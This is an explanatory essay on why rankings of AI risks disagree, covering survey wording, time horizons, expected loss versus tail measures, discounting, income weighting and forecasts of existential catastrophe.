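# Ranking and comparing AI risks across time horizons and objectives

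## What a ranking of AI risks consists of

A ranking of AI risks is a list of harms that artificial intelligence could cause or worsen, ordered from most to least serious. Insurers, companies, governments and research groups make these lists to decide where money and attention should go first. The harms range from fraud with cloned voices and faulty medical advice to mass unemployment and the loss of human control over AI systems. The lists disagree, often widely. A good part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things over different periods rather than from different views about AI itself.

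On 14 January 2026, the insurer Allianz (2026) published its annual Risk Barometer, in which 3,338 risk managers and other insurance and risk professionals named the main business risks for the year ahead. AI came second, with 32% of responses, behind cyber incidents with 42%. The World Economic Forum (2026), the foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, published its *Global Risks Report 2026* the same day. It had surveyed roughly 1,300 people in business, universities, government, civil society and international organisations on 33 global risks. They put "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten.

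### Why the places differ

A risk's rank depends partly on the time horizon, the period over which someone counts harm. For its two-year and ten-year outlooks, the World Economic Forum asked the same people the same question about the same 33 risks, using the same scale from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity). AI's average score rose from 3.50 over two years to 5.28 over ten, and its rank rose from 30th to 5th. Since only the horizon changed, it is the natural explanation for the difference. It explains AI's 8th place for 2026 much less well. If concern about AI is greater over longer horizons, AI should rank lowest for 2026, the nearest period, but it ranks 22 places higher for 2026 than over two years.

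What happened is that the question changed too. The wordings differ more than the headlines suggest:

| Survey | What respondents had to do | Horizon | What fixed the order | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | Name up to three most important risks for an industry they know well | Year ahead | Share of responses naming the risk | 2nd |
| World Economic Forum, current outlook | Select the one risk most likely to present a material global crisis | 2026 | Number of votes | 8th of 33 |
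| World Economic Forum, longer outlooks | Rate the likely impact of every risk from 1 to 7 | 2 and 10 years | Average score | 30th and 5th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum, executive survey | Select the five biggest threats to their own country | 2 years | Number of votes in each country | Top five in 20 of 116 economies |

The form of the question can change a ranking even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose ten people rate three risks. Six give A a 7, B a 6 and C a 1, while the other four give C a 7, B a 6 and A a 1. If each person may name only the worst risk, A gets six votes, C gets four and B gets none. Averaging the ratings instead puts B first with 6.0, ahead of A with 4.6 and C with 3.4. A single vote leaves out any risk that a person considers serious but not the most serious. Allianz's rule of up to three choices leaves out fewer such risks.

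Giving each respondent a single vote also leaves small margins between ranks. AI ranked 8th in the Forum's list for 2026 with votes from 4% of 1,302 respondents, or about 50 people. With half as many votes, it would have ranked somewhere between 10th and 17th.

The executive survey in the last row is a useful comparison because it has the same two-year horizon but differs in nearly everything else. More than 11,000 business leaders answered it, each about one country. AI came first in three countries and missed the top five in 96 of the 116 economies, so these answers do not contradict its 30th place for the world as a whole. But over a two-year horizon, AI can evidently rank first or far down a list, depending on who answers and whose losses they have in mind.

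### The five choices behind a ranking

Anyone who ranks AI risks chooses, knowingly or not, a list of risks, a time horizon, an objective function, a baseline and the evidence to use.

The list of risks defines which harms are compared and where one ends and the next begins. Allianz describes its AI category with three examples: implementation challenges, liability exposures, and misinformation and disinformation. The World Economic Forum lists misinformation as a separate risk. A respondent worried about deepfakes therefore adds to the AI total in Allianz's survey and to the misinformation total in the Forum's. Both surveys list cyber risk separately from AI, and the Forum's entry for unemployment includes jobs lost to automation.

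In the 2026 vote, each person chose exactly one risk, so the shares can be added to estimate how much this might matter. AI had 4%, misinformation 7% and cyber insecurity 3%, for a total of 14%, the same as armed conflict in second place. The AI-related share of the vote across these three entries is at most 14%, since much misinformation and hacking involves no AI. The Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th over two years because respondents may see its risks either as distant or as part of other risks on the list, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

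Allianz's list also changed. In 2025 the category was called "New technologies", with AI as the example, and it ranked 10th with 10% of responses. The rise to 32% surely reflects the spread of AI in business, but some of it may come from the new label, and the published figures don't show how much.

A time horizon can be misunderstood, even though it looks like the simplest of the five choices. Ten years include the first two, so if respondents had added up all the harm within each period, no risk could have scored lower over ten years than over two. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals, did score lower. It fell from 1st place to 19th, and the Forum's respondents expected its severity to ease. They seem to have pictured the state of the world around 2028 and around 2036, or to have graded each risk against the others in its period. Neither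 method adds up harm over a span of years, so the score of 5.28 does not measure the cumulative damage from AI by 2036.

The objective function is the rule that turns possible outcomes into the single quantity used to rank the risks. It has to account for both probability, which is how likely an event is within the horizon, and severity, which is how much harm the event would do. For 2026, the Forum asked about probability, specifically which risk is "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale". A crisis just over that threshold counts as much as the end of civilisation. For the longer outlooks, respondents rate "likely impact (severity)", which two people with identical beliefs can interpret differently. Suppose both think that AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster of the worst kind and will otherwise do little harm. One answers 7 because the disaster would be that bad,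 while the other answers 1 or 2 because it probably won't happen. The best-known way to combine probability and severity is expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, but neither survey's respondents were asked to calculate it.

An objective function also determines whose harm counts. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as one that could hurt a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. Allianz asked about risks to businesses, and its respondents named operational trouble, legal liability and damage to reputation as the main kinds of AI risk. A lawsuit over a chatbot's bad advice can seriously harm a company but be negligible as a share of world GDP. A slow loss of human influence over government and culture, which the Forum discusses at length, may be serious for the world without appearing in a company's accounts. AI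 can therefore rank 2nd for firms and 30th for the world without contradiction.

Even within one survey, respondents had to combine different kinds of harm into one number, because the Forum meant severity to cover effects on populations, the economy and environmental resources. That makes sense only if the harms are commensurable, meaning that they can be measured in a common unit and traded off against each other. Respondents would have to judge, for example, how many lives equal a lost forest or a recession. The Forum supplied no exchange rate, so each respondent used their own, and the average mixes more than a thousand of them.

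The scale from 1 to 7 is ordinal, meaning that it gives an order but not the distance between its steps. Averaging treats the steps as equal, though nobody has established that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Converting the averages into ranks then discards the distances between them. Between the two-year and ten-year outlooks, AI climbed 25 places, more than any other risk in the Forum's list, while biodiversity loss climbed 24, from 26th to 2nd. But biodiversity loss had the score that worsened most, so which risk rose fastest depends on whether one compares ranks or scores.

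The baseline is the level of protection that a rater assumes, such as present practice or added safeguards. For example, a firm might expect a theft of passwords one year in five and a harmful chatbot error one year in ten, at the same cost each time, so theft ranks first. If the firm assumes new login keys that cut theft to one year in fifty, the chatbot error ranks first. Both rankings are correct, but the firm would use the first to decide what to fix and the second to see which risks would remain afterwards. Neither the Forum's published questions nor Allianz's account of its method specifies a baseline. This matters for Allianz's survey because Allianz reports that 90% of those who answered a question about spending expected their company to need moderate or high investment against cyber incidents. Some of them may have assumed that protection when they rated cyber risk, while others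 may not have.

The last part of a ranking is the evidence behind its ratings. Both surveys collected opinions between August and November 2025, so they can't reflect anything AI systems did in 2026. The results also depend on who was asked. Allianz's 3,338 respondents include its own claims experts as well as customers, brokers and underwriters. Insurers also have evidence from the claims that customers file. Allianz's *AI Risk*, an article from later in 2026, reports that AI would not yet rank among the most significant causes of loss on claims data alone. Michael Daum, who heads Allianz's centre for AI claims, warns against taking comfort from this, because AI probably plays a part in many attacks and failures where nobody can prove it. Losses also tend to arrive some time after a technology spreads. Allianz can therefore rank AI second based on opinions and much lower based on claims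 without either ranking being a mistake. Claims show only provable losses that have already happened, while opinions can take future risks into account but are also influenced by fashion and alarm.

### Who makes the choices

Three professional groups do much of the specialist work on AI risk, and each tends to make the five choices in its own way.

Security engineers protect computer systems, and the data and services that depend on them, from people who mean to do damage. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes this work in terms of an asset, an adversary who wants to get at it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in. With AI, the asset may be the model, its training data or the task it performs. Engineers try to keep confidential information secret, prevent tampering with data and models, and keep the service running. They rank risks to help decide, for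 example, which flaw to repair first, what an AI agent may access, and whether a product is fit to launch.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. They want to protect the public from systems that work as built and still do the wrong thing. Many of them think about models more capable than any that exist, and about existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential). They need rankings to choose research problems, decide which tests a model should pass, and advise on whether a laboratory should train or release a more capable model.

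Governance specialists include lawyers, policy analysts, ethicists and officials. They focus on societal harm, meaning damage to groups, rights, institutions or the distribution of power and income, whether or not that damage has a price. They advise on what the law should forbid, what companies must disclose, who pays when something goes wrong, and which problems a regulator with a small staff should take up first.

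Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Someone who tries to trick a model into giving instructions for a weapon is using a security engineer's methods, perhaps on an alignment team, and the results may reach a regulator. The research literature is more divided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and from AI ethics, a field that supplies many governance arguments. They found that both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but that ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers focused on dangers that more capable systems may bring. They also used a language model to score how far each paper deals with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That label includes papers that never mention the other field, so it is better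 evidence of separation than of hostility.

Part of the trouble between security engineers and alignment researchers is vocabulary. Lin and colleagues propose separating the terms by intent. They define AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harm, and AI security as its capacity to withstand deliberate attack. They borrow an example from computer networks. Noise on a line can garble a message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. A checksum doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and forgery both leave the receiver with a wrong message, but they require different remedies.

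Either kind of failure can also cause the other, as when an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it. Some AI cases are also hard to classify by intent. If a criminal asks a model for malicious software and the model supplies it, the harm is deliberate, so it seems not to be a safety failure, but nobody has attacked the system, so it does not fit neatly under security either. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by many governments, uses "safety" broadly enough to include malicious use, as Lin and colleagues point out. Two lists of "AI safety risks" can therefore differ by a whole class of harms before anyone estimates probabilities.

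## How expected loss, tail risk and societal harm produce different orders

People can agree on a list of harms, and on the probability and size of each one, and still rank them differently. They only need different objective functions. Take three invented AI risks over a single year:

- Risk A is routine security incidents, such as stolen data and fraud, with a certain cost of $10 billion.
- Risk B is a catastrophe that would cost $50 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, it costs nothing.
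- Risk C is a certain loss of $4 billion to people with a quarter of the average income, for example because automated systems wrongly refuse them credit or benefits.

Assume that the losses from A and B fall on people with average incomes. Each of the three risks can then come first:

| Measure | A: security incidents | B: catastrophe | C: loss to poorer people | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | A |
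| Chance of losing more than $1 trillion | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | B |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | $10 billion | $500 billion | $4 billion | B |
| Expected loss weighted by income | $10 billion | $5 billion | $16 billion | C |

### What each measure counts

The formula for expected loss is a plain sum, in which each L is a possible loss and each p its probability:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

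The expected loss from Risk B, the catastrophe, is 0.0001 × $50 trillion, or $5 billion. This measure suits frequent losses. A bank that suffers thousands of small frauds a year will lose close to the expected amount. But Risk B will cost either nothing or $50 trillion, and a loss that large may leave no ordinary years to average it over. Expected loss leaves out both this spread and who bears the loss.

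The exceedance probability is the chance that the loss L will be greater than some threshold t:

exceedance probability = P(L > t)

The World Economic Forum's question about a "material crisis" in 2026 was of this kind, but it gave no figure for the threshold. The ranking depends on t. With a threshold of $1 trillion, only the catastrophe counts. With a threshold of $5 billion, the security incidents come first because they are certain to exceed it. How far a loss exceeds the threshold makes no difference, and losses below it count for nothing even when they add up. Two hundred risks like A would cost $2 trillion together, but each would score zero against a threshold of $1 trillion.

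Banks long relied on a related figure called value at risk, which is the smallest loss within the worst 1% (or some other share) of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) object in *Expected Shortfall* that this figure stays the same however large the losses beyond it are. For Risk B it is zero, since most of the worst 1% of years contain no catastrophe. The value at risk for several risks combined can also exceed the sum of their separate values. Suppose an analyst splits catastrophic AI risk into 200 independent routes, each like Risk B. Each route has a value at risk of zero, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 2%, so the value at risk for the whole list is $50 trillion.

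Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids both problems by averaging the losses in the worst share of outcomes, here called s:

CVaR = (1/s) × (the sum of probability × loss over the worst outcomes, until their probabilities add up to s)

In a million simulated years, Risk B would produce about 100 catastrophes, each costing $50 trillion. The worst 1% of years would consist of those 100 catastrophe years and 9,900 years with no loss. The average loss over these 10,000 years would be 100 × $50 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $500 billion.

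The 9,900 uneventful years can greatly change the CVaR, depending on how it is calculated. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) warn in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that simpler versions of the formula fail when a single outcome has a large probability, as "no loss" does here. Averaging only the losses above the value at risk gives $50 trillion, while averaging all outcomes at or above it includes every uneventful year and gives $5 billion. These two shortcuts differ by a factor of 10,000, so a CVaR figure for a rare catastrophe means little unless the analyst says how they calculated it.

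CVaR averages losses over the worst 1% of outcomes, so it leaves out the other 99% and hides differences within the worst 1%. A 1% chance of losing $500 billion has the same CVaR and the same expected loss as Risk B, though the world would surely recover from it more easily.

None of these measures takes account of who loses. A distributional weight does, by multiplying the expected loss of each group by a number w:

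weighted loss = w₁ × (expected loss of group 1) + w₂ × (expected loss of group 2) + …

In the example, w is the average income divided by the group's income. A group with a quarter of the average income gets a weight of 4, so a $4 billion loss counts as $16 billion. The weights reflect only who bears the loss, not whether it was unjust, can be reversed, or damaged an institution.

The usual argument for such weights is that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often express this with a utility function, which converts consumption into welfare. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a standard one in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c^α, where c is consumption and α measures aversion to risk or inequality. If consumption is proportional to income, an α of 1 gives the weight of 4. An α of 2 gives a weight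 of 16 and would put Risk C at $64 billion, while an α of 0 removes the weighting.

### How far the inputs must move

Some of these orders are much more fragile than others. The table shows how far any one input would have to move, with the rest unchanged, before another risk came first:

| Ranking by | First | Another risk comes first if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | A | The catastrophe's probability rises above 1 in 5,000 or its cost above $100 trillion; the loss to poorer people rises above $10 billion; or the cost of security incidents falls below $5 billion |
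| CVaR, worst 1% | B | The catastrophe's probability falls below 1 in 500,000 or its cost below $1 trillion; or either of the other losses rises above $500 billion |
| Income-weighted loss | C | The loss to poorer people falls below $2.5 billion or their income rises above 40% of the average; the cost of security incidents rises above $16 billion; or the catastrophe's probability rises above 1 in 3,125 or its cost above $160 trillion |

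If the catastrophe's probability were doubled, its expected loss would equal that of the security incidents. I doubt anyone can estimate the yearly chance of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a factor of two, so the order of the two risks by expected loss is close to a guess.

Risk B's probability could be fifty times lower before the CVaR ranking changed, so that ranking looks more robust, but most of the margin comes from averaging only the worst 1% of outcomes. For any risk that has a probability below 1% and otherwise causes no loss, this CVaR is exactly 100 times the expected loss. Averaging the worst 10% of outcomes would put Risk B at $50 billion, and averaging the worst half would put it level with Risk A at $10 billion. Averaging all outcomes gives the expected loss again.

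The weighted order depends on α in much the same way. Risk C ranks first only if α is above about 0.66, and data about AI cannot determine what α should be.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Multiplying a loss by a fixed weight works for small losses but understates the harm of very large ones, because each dollar lost makes people poorer, and losing the next dollar then hurts more. If Risk B halved everyone's income, an α of 1 would make the harm about 39% greater than the fixed weight implies, or $6.9 billion instead of $5 billion. If it took 99% of everyone's income and α were 2, the harm would be 100 times what the fixed weight implies. The harm grows without limit as income approaches zero.

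That matters most when the probabilities have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer more slowly than exponentially. If every tenfold increase in the loss makes it ten times less likely, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 trillion comes with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $500 trillion, and so on. Each step adds another $5 billion to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. If each tenfold increase made the loss a hundred times less likely, the tail would still be fat, but the total would converge to about $5.6 billion.

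Dollar losses are bounded because the world has only so much to lose. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) still arrives at an unbounded loss by measuring welfare instead of dollars. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of unknown width, which analysts have to estimate from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the fat tails entirely.

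As outcomes get worse on this logarithmic scale, their probability falls only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of that extra unit is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It concerns expected marginal utility, which is roughly the amount people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. Expected welfare loss can also be infinite under similar conditions.

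An obvious repair is to cap the loss. Weitzman does this with a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With an α of 2, one plausible figure for that amount puts the minimum at about 1% of present consumption, where an extra dollar is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. A figure ten times higher puts the minimum at about 0.1%, where an extra dollar is worth about a million times as much. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends heavily on a number nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman sees only one legitimate way to avoid this problem: having strong independent reasons to believe that total damage is limited. A company may have such reasons for a flaw in one product, but it's hard to see who could have them for the loss of human control over AI.

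In reply, Nordhaus argues that the theorem holds only if tails are very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. To test whether real economies meet that condition, Nordhaus looked at changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of ten-year periods. From the shape of this tail, Nordhaus estimates that the theorem would need an α of at least 4, whereas Weitzman treats 2 as plausible.

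This evidence is useful, but it comes from national disasters. A country in ruins can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which might not be possible for anyone after a global catastrophe. Nordhaus doesn't claim to have ruled out the problem everywhere, and he lists "robotic enslavement" with asteroids among the events that justify attention to tail risk.

Nordhaus also describes a test that seems to me more useful than the theorem. A planner has to decide how far from an earthquake fault people may build. The planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then adds those with a 0.1% chance, a 0.01% chance and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the rare earthquakes may matter, but the method still works. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best distance.

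The same test works for AI risks. In the series where each step adds $5 billion, Risk B ties with the security incidents at the second step and ranks above them at the third, so anyone who stopped at the first step would report a different order.

The size of a risk doesn't settle what to do about it. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If no available measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may have no bearing on which measure is best. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The basic idea still holds after Nordhaus's reply, at least as a warning against cutting off the tail without checking whether the answer changes.

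### The problem of tiny probabilities

Giving heavy weight to tail risks can, awkwardly, justify huge spending to prevent extremely unlikely disasters. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the utility function Weitzman uses, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, because a collision would reduce consumption to zero, which is infinitely bad.

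Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later brought it into the academic literature. A stranger asks a passer-by for money and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. The passer-by is almost sure the stranger is lying, but however low a probability the passer-by gives the story, the stranger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it.

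Rankings of AI risks are open to the same trick. Someone can move a scenario to the top of an expected-loss ranking by claiming a larger loss, without showing that the scenario is likely. With a probability of one in a trillion, a scenario would overtake Risk A once its supposed loss passed $10 sextillion. No economy is that large, but people who count all the lives that might exist in the future can reach enormous totals. CVaR is even easier to manipulate, because with a 1% share the supposed loss needs to be only a hundredth as large. Exceedance probability is immune only because it ignores how bad the catastrophe is.

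*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson) defines fanaticism as the view that any tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also gives a version for harms, in which, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Most people find this absurd.

Wilkinson shares the intuition that tiny risks don't matter but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. If people treat small probabilities this way, this intuition is weak evidence that tiny risks don't matter.

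The more serious defence is that avoiding fanaticism also leads to absurdities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket gives a hundred years, with 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of working. After 50,000 swaps that each seem sensible, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for an enormous number of years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

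There are three possible responses, all hard to accept. The first is to take the final ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. The second is to refuse at least one swap, no matter how much larger the prize, which they call timid. The third is to deny that the last ticket is better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same choice arises for harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

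The most natural timid rule ignores any outcome with a probability below some cutoff, so its result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. With a cutoff of 1 in 50,000, Risk B counts because its probability is 1 in 10,000. But if someone splits it into ten separate routes to the same catastrophe, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the rule ignores all ten. Anyone drawing up a list of AI risks could make this split by accident.

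Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range except to break ties. Splitting a risk no longer makes a difference. But if the rule ignores the worst 0.1%, Risk B scores zero and comes last. CVaR ranks it first because it counts the outcomes that this rule ignores.

Another timid option is to put an upper limit on how good or bad things can be. But the value of an action then depends on how close the world already is to the limit. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might count for almost nothing if enough good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies. In Wilkinson's version, the right choice today can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, since another year of a miserable life doesn't seem to matter any less when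 there have already been many.

Fanaticism is still hard to accept, because Beckstead and Thomas also find that reckless theories conflict with plausible principles of choice and rank any chance of an infinite good above the certainty of any finite one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, concludes only that the intuitions against fanaticism can't all be satisfied in full generality, which leaves room for a more limited caution about tiny probabilities.

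I think the probabilities in these puzzles are mostly too extreme to matter for ranking AI risks. Nordhaus's earthquake planner considers chances as low as 1 in 10,000 per year, and nobody would call that planner a fanatic. The worry becomes serious when a risk ranks high because a probability without any real grounds is multiplied by a loss with no clear limit. The ranking then depends mostly on how large a disaster its author was willing to imagine.

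### Harms that resist a loss figure

Income weights deal with one part of societal harm, the distribution of losses. Rights and institutions raise a problem that better weights won't solve.

Giving a harm a loss figure implies that a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh it. Suppose that Risk C comes from a benefits agency's faulty software, and that the agency later repays the full $4 billion. The victims' financial loss is then roughly zero, so C falls to last place. But if the agency denied people a hearing or singled them out by ethnicity, repayment doesn't undo that. Many people think rights protect individuals from having their losses traded for other people's gains. A government may not jail an innocent person even if everyone else would gain more than the prisoner loses, yet a ranking that adds up gains and losses would allow it. Courts do award money when someone's rights have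 been violated, but an agency's willingness to pay compensation doesn't entitle it to violate them.

Money values are also usually based on what people would pay, which depends on their wealth, so a rich person's vote would be worth more than a poor person's. An analyst could choose weights that make all votes equal, but that equality would come from a political principle the analyst already held, not from a measurement of loss.

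Loss of democratic control is even harder to rank. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how sustained AI-generated disinformation could make collective decisions impossible, and it classifies a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. Such a regime might run the economy well, so its expected loss could be negative if measured by income alone.

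People would lose the ability to decide together what matters, including how to weigh income against liberty or present harms against future ones. A regime that controlled what they read might influence their answers to any later survey about how much they minded. They would also be unable to vote the regime out, so a one-year loss figure would miss most of the harm.

Some definitions of catastrophic harm don't require different harms to be measured in a common unit. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths and severe disruption of the global social and political order as two examples. Either is enough, so the definition can be applied without converting political disruption into an equivalent number of deaths. However, it doesn't establish which harm is worse.

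An official who spends the last $1 million of a budget on preventing fraud instead of protecting elections has chosen between them, even if no one stated how much each matters relative to the other. This is the usual objection to refusing to assign relative values to different harms, and it is a good reason to make such choices openly. But the choice shows only what the official was willing to give up, and the people whose elections went unprotected may never have agreed to that trade.

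## How the time horizon changes the order

If the three risks in the example stay the same every year, a longer time horizon doesn't change their order. Over ten years, the expected losses are $100 billion from security incidents (Risk A), $50 billion from the catastrophe (Risk B) and $40 billion from the loss to poorer people (Risk C), each ten times the one-year figure. A rare catastrophe has more time to happen over a longer horizon, but routine losses also have more time to add up.

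The chance of seeing the catastrophe does rise. If p is its probability in one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. What remains is the chance that it happens at least once:

chance of at least one event in T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

With an annual probability p of 1 in 10,000, Risk B has just under a 0.1% chance of happening at least once in ten years, about 1% in a century and 9.5% in a thousand years. The rise from 0.01% to 9.5% doesn't justify ranking the catastrophe above the security incidents by expected loss, because the incidents cost $10 trillion over the same thousand years, about twice the catastrophe's expected loss.

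Threshold measures behave differently. Ranking by the chance of losing more than $1 trillion puts the catastrophe first over one year, but the security incidents first over any period longer than a century, because by then their total losses are certain to exceed $1 trillion. Keeping the same threshold over a longer horizon therefore changes the question being answered.

### Risks that grow

Expected losses change places only if the risks develop differently over time. Suppose the catastrophe's yearly probability doubles every year, perhaps because AI systems become more capable, while the other risks stay constant. These are the running totals in billions of dollars:

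| Years counted | A: security incidents | B: catastrophe, constant | B: catastrophe, doubling | C: loss to poorer people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 75 | 16 |

The catastrophe whose probability doubles every year ranks first from year three. Two analysts with identical beliefs would therefore disagree about the worst risk if one counted two years and the other three. If the probability grew more slowly, the catastrophe would rank first later, in year four at 50% growth a year, year eight at 20% and year fifteen at 10%. If the cost of security incidents also doubled every year, the catastrophe would never overtake them.

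Doubling can't last, of course. The yearly probability would reach 82% in year fourteen and pass 100% in year fifteen. When the probability changes from year to year, the formula multiplies the separate chances of getting through each one:

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T)

If the annual probability doubles every year, the chance over ten years is 9.9%, compared with 0.1% if the probability stays constant. About half of the 9.9% comes from the tenth year, which forecasters know least about.

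### Permanent losses and discounting

So far, each loss has come all at once. Suppose instead that the catastrophe, if it happens this year, lowers world output by $1 trillion a year forever. The ranking then depends on how many years of damage someone counts, even though the risk is still only this year's. Over ten years the damage is $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion. Over a century the expected loss is $10 billion, the same as that from this year's security incidents, and over all future years it is infinite.

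Discounting makes the total finite by giving later losses less weight. With a yearly discount rate r, a loss that comes in t years has this value today:

value today = loss ÷ (1 + r)^t

A loss of $1 trillion every year for ever is then worth $1 trillion ÷ r, and the choice of r decides the order:

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion lost in 100 years | Value today of $1 trillion lost every year for ever | Expected loss at 1 in 10,000 | Place among the three risks |
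|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $52 billion | $33 trillion | $3.3 billion | Last |
| 1% | $370 billion | $100 trillion | $10 billion | Level with A |
| 0.1% | $905 billion | $1,000 trillion | $100 billion | First |

A high discount rate works much like a short horizon. At 3%, about 95% of the value of the permanent loss comes from the first hundred years, compared with about 10% at a rate of 0.1%.

Discounting can also stop a slowly growing risk from ever catching up. If the original $50 trillion catastrophe became 1% more likely each year, its expected loss would overtake that of the security incidents after about 130 years without discounting, but never at a 3% discount rate. If all the losses follow the same timetable, the discount rate doesn't change the order.

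Economists discount future money because money held now can be invested, and because they expect later generations to be richer and so to value each dollar less. Neither reason clearly applies to deaths, and the second fails if the catastrophe makes later generations poor. Some economists still use a rate of around 0.1%, to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to bear the loss. This rate is awkward in a ranking of existential risks because it already includes an estimate of those risks.

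### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

Thoughtful people judge very differently whether the yearly risk from AI is growing, constant or about to peak. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 of them in April and May 2023.

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and the other two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read, argued online and met in pairs to summarise each other's views. They also looked for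 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this more narrowly than many writers do, as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. A permanent tyranny over a prosperous population would not count. They also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The group medians were:

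| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider set, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set, whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

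Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole span, which is why the sceptics' medians for the three periods total more than 30%.

The groups look much closer over a thousand years, partly because the horizon is longer and partly because the set of harms is wider. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final probability was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Widening the set of harms while keeping the 2100 horizon cuts that ratio to less than five, and extending the horizon then cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, the wider set increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer horizon reduces it to 10. The horizon therefore explains some of the disagreement, but how much depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

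The groups also expect the risk to change differently over time. Spread evenly over the years, the concerned group's figures come to about 0.45% a year until 2100 and 0.03% a year in the century after that. The sceptics' figures hardly change, at 0.10% and 0.12%. Counting a thousand years instead of stopping at 2100 raises the concerned group's total by only a seventh but roughly quadruples the sceptics'. People who fear an AI catastrophe soon don't need a long horizon to rank it high, so only the sceptics' ranking depends on one.

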